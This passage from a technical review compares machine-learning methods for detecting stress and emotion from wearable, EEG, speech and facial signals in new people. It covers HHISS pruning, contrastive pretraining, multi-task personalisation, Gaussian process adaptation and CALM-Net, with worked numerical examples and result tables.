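About 30% of the weights survived the first intersection. If the choices for the 32 training people had been unrelated, practically none would have survived, since 0.5³² is about one in four billion. Some of the overlap comes from the factor |θ| rather than from shared physiology. This factor is the same for everyone, so a large weight tends to score highly in every person.

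Removing 70% of the weights also erases much of what the network has learned. HHISS therefore retrains all the weights, including those set to zero, until the network reaches a target accuracy, then prunes again. Over several rounds, the share of weights kept rose to about 40%.

The last component is continuous labels, which soften the all-or-nothing label each window gets from its task. During retraining, a second loss compares the pruned network's output with that of the original large network. If the original gave a window from a stress task a 60% probability of stress, this loss pulls the pruned network towards 60%, while the ordinary label pulls it towards 100%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this leads to a flatter minimum, where small changes in the weights hardly change the loss, and that flat minima generalise better. They distinguish the method from knowledge distillation, in which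 a small network learns to imitate a larger one, but the loss has the same form. When they removed one component at a time, accuracy fell most when they left out the pruning.

### HHISS on methadone patients, nurses and drivers

Xiao and colleagues trained on data from 32 healthy volunteers and tested on data from 14 others and from 25 people with opioid use disorder who took methadone daily. The methadone group had 14 sessions before the day's dose and 15 after it. All participants watched a calming video, counted and answered simple questions. They then watched a stressful video, named the ink colours of mismatched colour words, took the Trier test and recalled a distressing memory. Two further tests used recordings from daily life. The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing gives 50%.

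| Test data | Ordinary training | Best competing method | HHISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 new healthy volunteers | 76.7% | 82.9% | 83.7% |
| Opioid use disorder, before methadone | 65.4% | 67.5% | 71.8% |
| Opioid use disorder, after methadone | 68.8% | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| 15 nurses at work | 57.0% | 59.4% | 61.8% |
| Two people with opioid use disorder, five days in all | 51.6% | 62.6% | 72.7% |

The best competitor differs from row to row. Averaged over the two laboratory groups with opioid use disorder, HHISS scored 75.0% and the best single competitor 70.0%. On drivers in Tunisia, stressed by city traffic, HHISS reached about 74%. A method that adapts to each user's unlabelled data during use averaged 67.7% on the groups with opioid use disorder, barely above the 67.1% of ordinary training. This result counts against *DAMSDAN*'s view for at least one kind of adaptation.

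HHISS still needs calm data from each new user, because it measures every feature as a change from that person's first three calm windows, which together last one minute. Someone also has to know that the person was calm during that minute.

The order of the tasks may also help the detector. The calm period came first in the volunteers' sessions, in WESAD and in the driving data, so any signal that drifts upward during a session will look like stress. Movement may also reveal which task a person is doing, as it did in WESAD. Without the accelerometer, accuracy rose slightly on healthy volunteers but fell sharply on the patients. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the two groups move alike during the tasks even though their bodies react differently. Neither shortcut helps much on a hospital ward, where HHISS scored 62%.

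The tests are also small. With 14 healthy test people, one person accounts for 7 points of the score, far more than HHISS's 0.8-point lead over the best competitor in that row. The 5-point lead on the patients is more convincing because HHISS also led when Xiao and colleagues trained it on 12 people from WESAD instead, scoring 82.0% on the healthy volunteers against 76.5% for the next best method. Scores on the patients were 1 to 3 points lower after training on both datasets together than after training on the healthy volunteers alone.

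### Pulling together people who saw the same film

Brain activity in people who watch the same film rises and falls partly in step. CLISA, short for contrastive learning for inter-subject alignment, uses this to train an EEG network before it sees any emotion labels. As *PhysioSync* (2025) describes it, CLISA takes five-second segments from each trial and pairs them across viewers. Two viewers' recordings of the same stimulus form a matching pair, and recordings of different stimuli do not match. The network turns each recording into a list of numbers z and minimises

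L = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ].

Here j is the matching recording, k runs over all the candidates, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. With τ = 0.1, a match at similarity 0.5 and two non-matches at 0.3, the fraction is 148 / (148 + 20 + 20) = 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If the match were also at 0.3, the fraction would be a third and the loss 1.10. Training reduces the loss, so it moves matching recordings closer together than non-matching ones. Researchers then fit an emotion classifier to the resulting features, without needing training data from a new viewer.

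Matching pairs exist only if people saw the same thing, so recordings of daily life can't provide them. People also react differently to the same film, as *Learning Domain- and Class-Disentangled Prototypes for Domain-Generalized EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) points out. If one viewer finds a scene funny and another finds it embarrassing, CLISA still pulls their recordings together, though the two are only sure to share the picture and soundtrack. The loss directly rewards recognising the clip, the same shortcut Xu and Plataniotis measured in other networks. Methods of this kind therefore need a test in which both the people and the clips are new.

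Some methods do the reverse. CLOCS, developed for medical recordings, treats two segments from the same patient as a match and segments from different patients as non-matches, so patients are easy to identify from its features. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* suggests why this might help with new people. If identity occupies a clearly separate part of the features, a later classifier can more easily distinguish it from the person's state.

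### A 2026 method that uses both ideas

*Region-Aware Spatiotemporal Modeling with Collaborative Domain Generalization for Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RSM-CoDG, an EEG network that removes information about who a person is at one stage and keeps it at another. During training, the network rescales and mixes each person's 310 EEG features using a matrix specific to that person. For a new person, it uses the average of those matrices. It then combines features from electrodes within six brain regions and tracks changes over short and long periods.

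Three terms join the usual classification loss. One reduces the distance between the average features of every pair of training people:

L_mean = average over pairs (i, j) of ‖ mean f_i − mean f_j ‖.

Another term is a contrastive loss on the network's attention weights, which determine how much each feature and moment counts. It makes these weights similar within a person and different between people. The remaining term discourages features from duplicating one another.

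In leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) tests, RSM-CoDG reached 86.4% on SEED (three emotions), 71.6% on SEED-IV (four) and 62.8% on SEED-V (five). Across the three datasets, removing the distance term lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 3.4 points, removing the contrastive term lowered it by 1.3 to 2.7 points, and removing the third term lowered it by less than one point. DANN and MS-MDA, which adapt using the test person's unlabelled recording, scored 81.7% and 81.4% on SEED in the same comparison.

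That result favours generalisation over adaptation, but SEED's balanced schedule suits a method that makes people's averages equal, as it suits alignment. Training used early stopping, and the paper describes no separate group of people for choosing when to stop. The lead over the next best network was 2.2 points, while the standard error of the average is 1.9 points, given a standard deviation of 7.2 across 15 people.

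### Pretrained models for wearables, EEG, speech and faces

Pretraining addresses the shortage of people more directly. Researchers train a network on a large pool of recordings without emotion labels, then either freeze it and fit a small classifier to its output, or continue training the whole network on a labelled dataset (fine-tuning). The pool in *SPOTR* (2026) contains EEG, ECG and PPG recordings from more than 450,000 people.

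Skin conductance has much less public data. Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, gathered 29 datasets with about 23,000 hours from 731 people. They used 20 of the datasets, with 436 people, to train a network called UME, and kept nine for testing. UME is also trained contrastively, but each matching pair consists of two copies of the same one-minute window, distorted to imitate problems such as a loose strap. The network therefore learns to ignore sensor faults, but not differences between people. The researchers also tried training a network to fill in hidden parts of the signal, but this produced no useful features.

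They applied no per-person normalisation, because someone who has just put on the device can't supply the data for it. The table gives balanced accuracy on people held out of the classifier's training. The "dummy" column gives the best result from a program that ignores the signal.

| Task | Dummy | Hand-designed EDA features | UME, frozen | UME, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low arousal, self-reported (WESAD) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
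| Stress or calm (HHISS volunteers) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mental load or relaxation (USILaughs) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| High or low arousal (Amigos) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| High or low liking (Amigos) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuned UME ranked first across the 14 experiments in which fine-tuning worked, some of which were on sleep and sensor faults. Training failed to converge in a fifteenth experiment, on engagement. On affect, UME sometimes clearly beat hand-designed features and sometimes did worse. For example, a set of 45 hand-designed features beat it on the 46 healthy volunteers from the HHISS study. Alchieri and colleagues conclude that neither UME nor the larger general-purpose models they tested solves the "cold-start" problem of a new user. They suspect that skin conductance alone contains too little information about the labels.

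Results on the HHISS volunteers allow a rough comparison of HHISS and UME. HHISS scored 83.7% on 14 of them, using heart, temperature and movement signals and a minute of calm data from each person. UME scored 60% using one signal and no calm baseline. The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but UME's pretraining on 436 people did not make up for having fewer sensors and no baseline.

EEG models are pretrained in one of two ways, according to *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*. In masked reconstruction, the network learns to fill in hidden stretches of the signal. In the second method, it also learns to tell people apart, as CLOCS does. Because the largest of these models have hundreds of millions of parameters, researchers often freeze most of the network and train only a small part for the new task or person. The survey attributes the models' strong results on new people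 to the variety of people in their training data. The main emotion datasets are still small, though, so the final classifier learns to recognise emotions from the data of perhaps 15 people.

Speech models have far more unlabelled material to learn from. wav2vec 2.0, released in 2020, was trained on tens of thousands of hours of audiobooks to pick the right content for hidden stretches from several candidates. Researchers fine-tune such models on emotional speech from some speakers and test them on others. In many emotional speech collections, actors repeat the same few sentences, so the test speakers may say the same words as the training speakers, just as new viewers in SEED watch the same films. Models that read facial expressions often start from a network trained to recognise individuals in large photo collections, so features that distinguish people can evidently help with reading expressions.

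### Matching signals to words

Contrastive signal-language pretraining (CLSP) matches a person's signals with a text description of an emotional state instead of with a second viewer's signals. One encoder turns a window of EDA and PPG into a list of numbers, and another turns the description into a list of the same length. The loss has the same form as CLISA's, with the correct description as the match and the other descriptions in the batch as non-matches. The idea comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions (*EEG-CLIP*, 2025). CLSP was pretrained on a single dataset, EEVR.

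To classify a new window, the software encodes phrases such as "high arousal" and "low arousal" and picks the one whose encoding is closest to the signal's. If the similarities are 0.42 and 0.35 and τ is 0.1, the probabilities are 67% and 33%. The classes are defined by words, so the software doesn't have to be trained on the new dataset. The text encoder also places related words near each other, which helps when one dataset uses the label "tense" and another uses "anxious".

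Most affect datasets contain no descriptions, so for their FEEL benchmark Singh and colleagues wrote richer descriptions of each class. They also added a small network that turns each signal window into an extra piece of the prompt, so that the prompt changes with the signal. They trained on half of each dataset's participants, using 5%, 25% or 50% of the windows in each class, and tested on the other half. They rescaled each participant's signals by that participant's own mean and spread, which required unlabelled recordings from the test participants.

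Text descriptions have an advantage over shared films if they are the participants' own accounts. Two people who felt differently during the same clip then have different targets, so the network isn't trained to treat their feelings as the same. But when the model is used, "pleasant" is represented by the same list of numbers for everyone. Anna's and Ben's signals are identical, so CLSP gives both the same answer. The adjustable prompt doesn't change this because it depends only on the signal.

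### When person-specific information is worth keeping

Anna and Ben are an extreme case, but they show how invariance can reduce accuracy. Suppose 80% of people respond like Anna and 20% like Ben. A model that follows the majority is right 75% of the time for people like Anna and 25% for people like Ben, which averages 65%. A perfectly invariant model ignores gamma power and is right 50% of the time for everyone. This helps people like Ben, for whom the majority model is worse than guessing, but lowers accuracy by 25 points for people like Anna.

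A model can do better if some stable trait, such as the strength of a resting brain rhythm, correlates with the direction of the gamma response. If the trait sorted 90% of new people correctly, accuracy would average 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. But adversarial training and other invariance methods remove a feature like the resting rhythm, because it helps identify the person and carries no information about momentary emotion. RSM-CoDG's averaged matrix has a similar effect. If gamma had a weight of +1 for half of the training people and −1 for the other half, the average weight used for a new person would be zero.

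HHISS's results suggest that such traits exist, and medication timing may be one. After training on the 32 healthy volunteers, HHISS scored 71.8% on people who had not yet taken the day's methadone. After training on about 11 sessions from that group, it scored 80.1% on the group's other members. For people who had taken their dose, the corresponding scores were 78.2% and 81.5%. Averaged over all three groups, training on healthy people gave 77.9% and training on the much smaller pre-dose group gave 78.6%. Patients' data were therefore at least as useful per person, especially for similar patients, although Xiao and colleagues conclude that a robust detector doesn't need data from patients.

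They also tried the simplest form of invariance, keeping only the 257 features that did not differ significantly between groups. Accuracy on the patients averaged 65.6%, against 67.1% with all 340 features. Discarding the features that varied did not help, though the loss was small and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that a feature is the same in everyone.

UME's results on WESAD are less clear. For self-reported valence, no set of features beat the dummy on new people, but frozen UME reached 0.63 when the training data included earlier parts of the same person's recording. This would make sense if skin conductance reflects valence differently in different people. For arousal, however, the pattern was reversed, with success on new people but not on later parts of familiar people's recordings. With 15 people and one session each, either result could be due to chance in which states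 fell in the test portion.

Removing person-specific information helps when it is mostly a nuisance. HHISS gained its lead by keeping only shared weights, and RSM-CoDG gained about three points by bringing people's averages together. Stress suits this approach because most people share a common response to it, some rise in arousal. The common pattern for valence is weaker, so a model that discards everything personal may have little left to work with. Learning which way a new user responds then requires that user's own labels, unless a measurable trait reveals it.

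## Multi-task learning with each person as a task

A month of daily questionnaires gives about 30 labels per person. That is far too few to train a separate neural network for each person, but it may be enough to fit a small part of one. Multi-task learning trains one model on several related prediction tasks, with some parameters shared by all tasks and others specific to one. If each task is to predict one person's mood, training fits the shared parameters to everyone's data and only the small person-specific part to that person's own labels.

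*Multi-task, Multi-Kernel Learning for Estimating Individual Wellbeing* (Jaques, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) instead used related dimensions of students' wellbeing as tasks. Such a model can use stress reports to improve its mood predictions, but it may still give the same prediction for any two people with the same readings. Jaques later worked on treating each person as a task, explaining in Computer Vision News (2021) that what makes one person stressed can have the opposite effect on someone else. Anna and Ben, the two viewers whose gamma power has opposite links to pleasure, are an example.

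### How many parameters a few labels can support

Suppose 100 people wear a watch for 30 days and report each evening whether they felt stressed. Software condenses each day into 30 features, which are the input to a small network with one hidden layer of 20 units and a single output. The hidden layer has 620 parameters (30 × 20 weights and 20 offsets), and the output layer has 21 (20 weights and one offset).

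| Design | Parameters in all | Labels available to fit each output layer |
|---|---|---|
| One network for everyone | 641 | 3,000 |
| A whole network per person | 64,100 | 30 |
| Shared hidden layer, an output layer per person | 2,720 | 30 |
| Shared hidden layer, an output layer per group of 20 people | 725 | 600 |

Training a separate network for each person would mean fitting 641 parameters to 30 labels. Sharing the hidden layer leaves only 21 parameters to fit to each person's labels alone. That is still a lot for 30 labels, so designers usually pull each person's weights towards a common value.

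How hard to pull depends on how much people differ. Suppose stress scores run from 0 to 100, and the quantity to learn is how much a person's score rises after a short night. The true rise varies between people with a standard deviation τ of 5 points, and a single short night measures it with an error σ of 20 points. The population average is then typically off by 5 points for any one person. A person's own average over n short nights is off by 20/√n, so it takes 16 short nights to do as well. The best estimate combines the two and gives the person's own average a weight of

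τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

After four short nights the weight is 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2 and the error is 4.5 points. After 16 nights the weight is 0.5 and the error is 3.5 points, better than either average alone. After 400 nights the weight is 0.96, and other people's data hardly matter. If people did not differ, τ would be zero and a personal parameter would only add noise. Sharing therefore helps most when people differ somewhat and each has few labels.

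Some personal layers are much larger than 21 parameters. *Hypergraph Multi-Modal Learning for EEG-based Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2025) describes a network that passes each person's EEG through a separate matrix before the shared layers. The matrix has one row and one column per electrode, so it would have 3,844 entries per person with SEED's 62 electrodes. Each SEED session has only 15 labelled clips. Each matrix starts close to the identity matrix, which leaves the signal unchanged, so each person's model begins near the shared one and moves away from it only as their data require.

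### Three models of students' next-day wellbeing

The best-known test of treating each person as a task used the SNAPSHOT study, which followed college students for a month each. *Identifying objective physiological markers* describes over 145,000 hours of data from 201 students aged 18 to 25 at one university, with 1.8 men for every woman. *Personalized Multitask Learning for Predicting Tomorrow's Mood, Stress, and Health* (Taylor, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) combined the students' surveys with data from wearable sensors, phone logs and the weather to predict how each student would rate their mood, stress and health the next day. This is harder than recognising a current state because the model has no readings from the day it predicts.

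According to *Using behavioral rhythms and multi-task learning to predict fine-grained symptoms of schizophrenia*, Taylor and colleagues grouped people with similar personality traits and behaviour and treated prediction for each group, rather than each individual, as a task. In the formulas below, t can stand for a person or for such a group.

The first model is a neural network whose hidden layers serve everyone and whose final layers belong to one task. If h(x) is the output of the shared layers for a day x, the predicted probability of, say, a good mood is

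p_t(x) = s(w_t · h(x) + b_t),

where s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and w_t and b_t are the weights and offset of task t. Each training example updates the shared layers and the final layer of its own task. For Anna and Ben, the shared layers could output +1 for high gamma power and −1 for low. A weight of 1.10 for Anna and −1.10 for Ben then gives the right probabilities for both, 75% and 25% for high gamma power. A single output layer would have to settle on one sign.

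Multi-task multi-kernel learning shares less. A kernel measures how similar two days are, and this method computes one for each type of data, such as phone use or skin conductance. Each task then mixes them with its own weights:

K_t(x, x′) = Σ_m β_t,m · k_m(x, x′), with every β_t,m at least 0 and Σ_m β_t,m = 1.

Suppose two days have a similarity of 0.9 in phone use and 0.2 in skin conductance. For a group with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their overall similarity is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. For a group with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it is 0.41. Each task classifies a new day by its similarity to that task's own labelled days, and a penalty such as

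ν · Σ_{s<t} ‖β_s − β_t‖²

keeps the weights of different tasks close together. The tasks therefore tell one another which types of data matter, but not whether more phone use goes with a better or a worse mood. Each task has to learn that from its own labels, so a group with little data gets less help than it would from a shared network.

The third model is a hierarchical Bayesian version of logistic regression. Each task has its own weights w_t, and a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over possible groupings, decides which tasks have the same ones:

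P(y = 1 | x, t) = s(w_t · x), w_t ~ G, G ~ DP(α, G₀).

G₀ is the distribution that new sets of weights are drawn from, and α controls how readily new groups form, so the number of groups does not have to be fixed in advance. Before any labels are taken into account, if n tasks already have groups, the next task joins a group of n_k members with probability n_k / (n + α) and starts a new group with probability α / (n + α).

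Suppose six people respond like Anna, four respond like Ben, and α is 1. Before providing any labels, an eleventh person has a 6/11 probability of belonging to Anna's group, 4/11 of belonging to Ben's and 1/11 of starting a new one. This person then labels ten windows, of which three fit Anna's pattern and seven fit Ben's. If each label is three times as likely under the pattern it fits, the ten labels together are 3⁴ = 81 times as likely for someone in Ben's group as for someone in Anna's. Ignoring the possibility of a new group, the odds that this person belongs to Ben's group are 81 × 4/6 = 54 to 1. Ten labels are enough here because they are only used to choose between two sets of weights already learned from other people.

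*Using behavioral rhythms and multi-task learning to predict fine-grained symptoms of schizophrenia* describes another way to share, in which all tasks use the same small set of features but weight them differently.

Taylor and colleagues report large improvements over ordinary machine learning when the tasks accounted for individual differences. Jaques, Taylor and colleagues put the improvement in accuracy at 13–23% in a summary dated 2017, the year the paper first appeared.

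A gain like that can come from two sources. A task's final layer can learn how its members' signals relate to their feelings, and its offset b_t can learn their usual ratings, which takes no sensor data. Yu, Klerman and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized wellbeing prediction using behavioral, physiological and weather data*, built personalised multi-task models of the same three ratings for college students who took part for 30 or 90 days, and predicted up to seven days ahead. Today's readings are probably less useful for predicting next week's ratings than tomorrow's, while a person's usual rating stays about as useful, so the offset may matter more for longer-range predictions.

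### A Gaussian process that starts from the population

Jaques, Rudovic and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Tomorrow's Mood, Health, and Stress Level using Personalized Multitask Learning*, treated each person as a separate task and predicted the ratings on a continuous scale. They compared a multi-task network with a Gaussian process adapted to each person. Both did significantly better than their generic versions.

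A Gaussian process predicts the rating for a new day from the ratings of similar days, and also gives a variance that shows how uncertain the prediction is. To adapt one, researchers first fit it to the population, which gives a prediction m_S(x) for any day x. They then condition it on the user's own labelled days X_T and ratings y_T:

m(x) = m_S(x) + v(x, X_T) · (V + σ²I)⁻¹ · (y_T − m_S(X_T)).

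The last bracket holds the population model's errors on the user's labelled days. V is the covariance that remains between those days after the process has learned from the population, v(x, X_T) is the same covariance between the new day and each labelled day, and σ² is the noise in the ratings. The second term therefore moves the prediction by a share of the past errors, and the share is larger for days more similar to the new one.

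For example, the population model might predict a mood of 60 out of 100 when the user reports 40. If the remaining variance and the noise variance are both 100, the prediction for another day with the same readings changes by 100 / (100 + 100) × (−20) = −10, to 50. For a day with half that covariance with the reported day, the prediction falls by only 5 points.

This method adapts slowly to an unusual user when the population is large. Suppose the training data contain 100 days with the same readings from other people. The remaining variance falls from 100 to about 1, and the same report of 40 now moves the prediction by only 0.2 points. The process assumes that one function links readings to ratings in everybody, so plenty of data from other people leaves little variance in its prediction for this user too. Someone like Ben would need hundreds of labels to outweigh the data from a population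 of people like Anna.

Eleftheriadis, Rudovic and colleagues (2016), in *Gaussian Process Domain Experts for Model Adaptation in Facial Behavior Analysis*, object to the same assumption. Their method trains a second Gaussian process on the new person's labels alone, keeps a separate process for each training person, and averages all the predictions with weights that grow with confidence. With one population process and one personal process, the combined prediction is

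m = (m_S / V_S + m_T / V_T) / (1 / V_S + 1 / V_T).

If the population process predicts 60 with a variance of 100 and the personal process predicts 40 with a variance of 25, the combined prediction is 44.

They tried this on videos of 27 people watching YouTube clips, in which human coders had marked six facial muscle movements frame by frame. They trained the classifiers on 20 people, adapted them to a new person with labelled frames from the start of that person's video, and tested them on the rest. The table gives the average F1 score over the six movements, as a percentage.

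| Classifier | 10 labelled frames | 50 labelled frames | 500 labelled frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 other people only | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| The new person's frames only | 52.2 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| Population process conditioned on the new person | 56.5 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Separate processes, weighted by confidence | 58.7 | 60.6 | 60.2 |

The table is unusual in this literature because it shows separately how much the other people's data and the person's own data help. With 50 labelled frames from the person, training on those frames alone scored about a point higher than training on the other 20 people's data, and combining the two added another six points. Scores hardly change beyond 50 frames, probably because neighbouring frames of a video look almost the same.

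Most of the improvement came from the upper half of the face. With 50 labelled frames, the F1 score rose from 51.9 to 65.6 for lowering the brow and from 42.3 to 53.6 for raising the cheeks. The score for pulling up the corners of the mouth, as in a smile, rose by only one point. Resting brows differ between people, as in the example of the naturally low brow, so a few labels from the person should help most with the brow.

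Eleftheriadis and colleagues also used the method to adapt from frontal photographs to photographs taken at an angle of 30 degrees. With 1,200 labelled photographs at the new angle, a classifier trained on those alone was 98.4% accurate. Using the frontal data as well lowered accuracy, to 93.0% for the population process conditioned on the new photographs and 96.9% for the separate weighted processes.

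The gains on new people apply to the rest of the same video. A frame label also records a visible movement that a coder can check, whereas Jaques and colleagues predicted what a person would report about the next day.

### CALM-Net and the students' usual answers

Shaw, Simsiri and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Student Stress Prediction with Deep Multitask Network*, gave each student a small network of their own in addition to shared layers. They used StudentLife, a dataset of phone recordings and daily stress ratings from 48 Dartmouth College students over about ten weeks. They kept 23 students with more than 40 ratings each, leaving out one with 269 who might have dominated the shared layers. They sorted the remaining 1,183 ratings, about 51 per student, into below, at and above the median.

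CALM-Net summarises each hour of the day as counts of activity, sound, conversation and phone use. A recurrent network reads the 24 hours in order and compresses them into a short list of numbers, and a second recurrent network is trained to rebuild the hourly counts from that list. The training loss adds the rebuilding error to the classification error, which discourages the network from memorising a small number of labels. The list is then combined with other information, such as sleep and the time to the next deadline, and passed through shared layers to the student's own network.

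| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Earlier network using location data | 0.408 |
| Recurrent network, same for all students | 0.426 |
| Each student's most common rating, with no sensor data | 0.551 |
| Recurrent network with a part for each student | 0.586 |
| CALM-Net | 0.594 |

Shaw and colleagues' headline result is a 45.6% improvement, from 0.408 to 0.594. The third row gives a more useful comparison. CALM-Net scored 0.168 higher than the network that was the same for all students. Repeating each student's most common rating would have gained 0.125 of that, so about three quarters of the benefit of personalisation was available without phone sensing.

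Shaw and colleagues also varied the number of students. With five students, the version with personal networks scored 0.585, and with 23 it scored 0.594. The version without them fell from 0.47 to 0.426. This supports their claim that personal layers let a model cope with more people. But data from 18 more students raised the personalised score by only 0.009, so the model seems to have learned little about each student from the others. A comparison with models trained on one student at a time, like the second row of the table on faces, would have shown how much the sharing contributed.

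Luo, Deznabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic clustering via branched deep learning enhances personalization of stress prediction*, extended CALM-Net so that similar students share more of the network. Branched CALM-Net has several alternative versions of its middle layers, called branches, and learns during training which branch each student should use. At first every branch has the same weight for every student. A technique called Gumbel-softmax adds some random noise to the choice and gradually sharpens it until one branch has all the weight. Without the noise, a student who leans 60 to 40 towards one branch would have a share of

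0.6^(1/τ) / (0.6^(1/τ) + 0.4^(1/τ))

for that branch, where τ is a temperature that falls during training. The share is 60% at τ = 1 and 98% at τ = 0.1.

In a five-fold test on StudentLife, with every student's ratings in both the training and test sets, the network without personal layers had an F1 score of 0.479, CALM-Net 0.602 and Branched CALM-Net 0.605. A version with one output per group of students, whom Luo and colleagues had grouped using questionnaires on depression, loneliness, personality and other traits, scored 0.530. Their data had almost the same mix of ratings as the 2019 data, so always predicting each student's most common rating would probably score about 0.55 here too. If so, the version with trait-based groups did worse than this baseline, and the models with personal layers scored about 0.05 higher than it.

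Luo and colleagues also split the data chronologically, which is closer to real use. CALM-Net's score fell only from 0.602 to 0.581, and the network without personal layers stayed at 0.481. Personal layers therefore helped even when the test days were not scattered among the training days.

With the two higher stress levels merged into "stressed", 84.3% of CALM-Net's alerts were correct at a setting that caught 90% of stressed days. But 77.9% of all days counted as stressed, so alerts sent at random would have been correct 77.9% of the time.

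### A new person has no layer of their own

Someone who joins after training has no final layer of their own, so the gains above apply only to people who have already supplied labelled days. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that CALM-Net cannot predict the stress of a new student. This cold-start problem limits every design in which part of the model is specific to one person.

One way to handle a new person is to train an extra output layer on everyone and use it until that person has labels. Luo and colleagues tested this with LOSO. With no data from the new student, CALM-Net's general layer still beat the older location-based network, though they describe its performance as limited. The branched version did worse than plain CALM-Net at first, probably because it has more parameters to train. It did better once the system had a week of labelled data from the new student, with an F1 score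 of about 0.67 on three levels of stress.

That 0.67 is higher than the 0.605 from the five-fold test, where students had supplied far more data, but the two are not comparable because 0.67 is an average over students and 0.605 pools all the ratings. On two classes, the branched version scored 0.883 after one week of labels and 0.912 after two. If those are F1 scores for the stressed class, a program that always answered "stressed" would score about 2 × 0.779 / (1 + 0.779) = 0.876. One week of labels would then have improved on that program by only about 0.007, and two weeks by about 0.036.

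They repeated the LOSO test on WESAD with one-minute windows, adding a growing share of the new person's session to the training data. A Transformer, a network that weighs all parts of a sequence against each other, did much better than the recurrent network. With 20% of the session, it scored 0.761 without personal layers and 0.900 with them. With 60%, it scored 0.944 without them and 0.938 with them. Personal layers helped when there were few labels but made little difference once the shared network had been trained on most of the session. The spread across the 15 participants was about 0.1 in most of these results. The added labels came from the same session as the test windows, which makes the test easy, as with personalised models on WESAD generally.

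Another option is to assign the new person to a group by traits that they can report on the first day. Taylor and colleagues' subgroups of similar students suit this, since a personality questionnaire takes minutes and needs no mood ratings. *Improving Emotion Recognition Accuracy with Personalized Clustering* also groups users, but it uses a separate model for each cluster instead of multi-task learning. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2023), a survey of personalised affective computing, describes a system for lessons with a robot in which the network itself assigns each student to one of three learner profiles while predicting how engaged the student is.

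Grouping people by traits helps only if the traits predict how signals relate to feelings. In the earlier example, where 80% of people respond like Anna, treating everyone like her was right 65% of the time. A questionnaire that sorted 80% of new people correctly would only match that accuracy, and one that sorted about three in four correctly would do worse. Luo and colleagues' trait groups reached 0.530, compared with 0.602 for individual layers, so the questionnaires captured less than half of what the individual layers had learned about these students.

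More recent systems sort people by their signals. *Aligning Shared and Routed Experts for Cross-Subject EEG Generalization* (2026) describes SREA, a network with one part shared by everyone and several specialised parts, called experts. For each recording, SREA uses only the few experts whose typical examples are closest to the recording's features. A new person therefore gets a specialised model without providing any labels. SREA did better than earlier methods and large pretrained EEG models on seven public datasets covering different tasks. The paper argues that a purely shared model discards useful personal signals, while purely specialised ones miss structure that people have in common. But the routing depends only on the signal, so Anna and Ben, whose signals are identical, would be sent to the same experts.

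*Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) treats networks with a separate output per user as a compromise, since one user rarely provides enough data to train a deep model. Its method instead looks up labelled recordings similar to the current one and uses them to make the prediction, so it needs no new layer. A new user has no labelled recordings yet, so at first the method could only look up other people's.

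## Adapting a model with a few labels from its user

A user's own labels can show things that unlabelled recordings can't, such as which way that person's signals move when they feel stressed. Bolpagni, Pardini and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Stress Detection Using Biosignals from Wearables*, reviewed 32 studies that built personalised stress models, averaging about 40 participants each. Every method they found needed at least a few labels. The methods differ mainly in how many they need, which matters because labels are scarce in daily life.

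### What a week of prompts yields

Suppose a watch asks its user at six random moments a day whether they feel stressed, and the user answers 70% of the time. A week yields 6 × 7 × 0.7 ≈ 29 answers. If the user is stressed 5% of the time, only 1.5 of those answers report stress on average, and 23% of weeks have none. Collecting five stressed answers takes about 24 days. People may also skip prompts when they are under pressure. If this user answers 40% of the prompts that arrive during stress, a week yields 0.8 stressed answers on average.

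The watch can collect more stressed answers by prompting the user after it detects stress. The detector from earlier sections, which catches 80% of stressed windows and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones, is correct in 30% of its alerts for this user. If every prompt followed an alert, about nine of the 29 answers would report stress. But the watch would never prompt the user about stress it missed, so the labels could help reduce false alarms and little else. Splitting the prompts evenly between alerts and random moments yields about five stressed answers and still provides some check on missed stress.

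Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive System for Wearable Devices to Detect Stress Using Physiological Signals*, propose prompts of this kind but do not test them. Their system would first adapt a general model to the user's unlabelled data, then ask the user to confirm or deny each predicted episode. The user could correct the episode's start and end times or answer "I cannot tell". They could also report stress unprompted, which would recover some of the episodes the model missed.

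### Borrowing data from similar people

Grouping people by questionnaire answers or unlabelled signals needs no labels from the new user, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Personalized Deep Learning Models for Affect Recognition*, grouped people by age and gender or by personality and trained a separate network for each group. On WESAD, all three of their network designs did worse this way than when trained on everyone. Splitting 14 training people into groups leaves few in each, and age and gender may be weak predictors of how someone's body reacts to stress. Han and colleagues also describe an earlier phone study in which errors generally fell as the number of similar people in the training set rose from 5 to 500.

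*Methods for personalized affect recognition from physiological signals in real life* (Perz, 2024) covers work from 2022 that used group models to recognise new users' emotions in daily life. Each participant had supplied too few samples for a fully personal model. Even a week of personal data improved the results.

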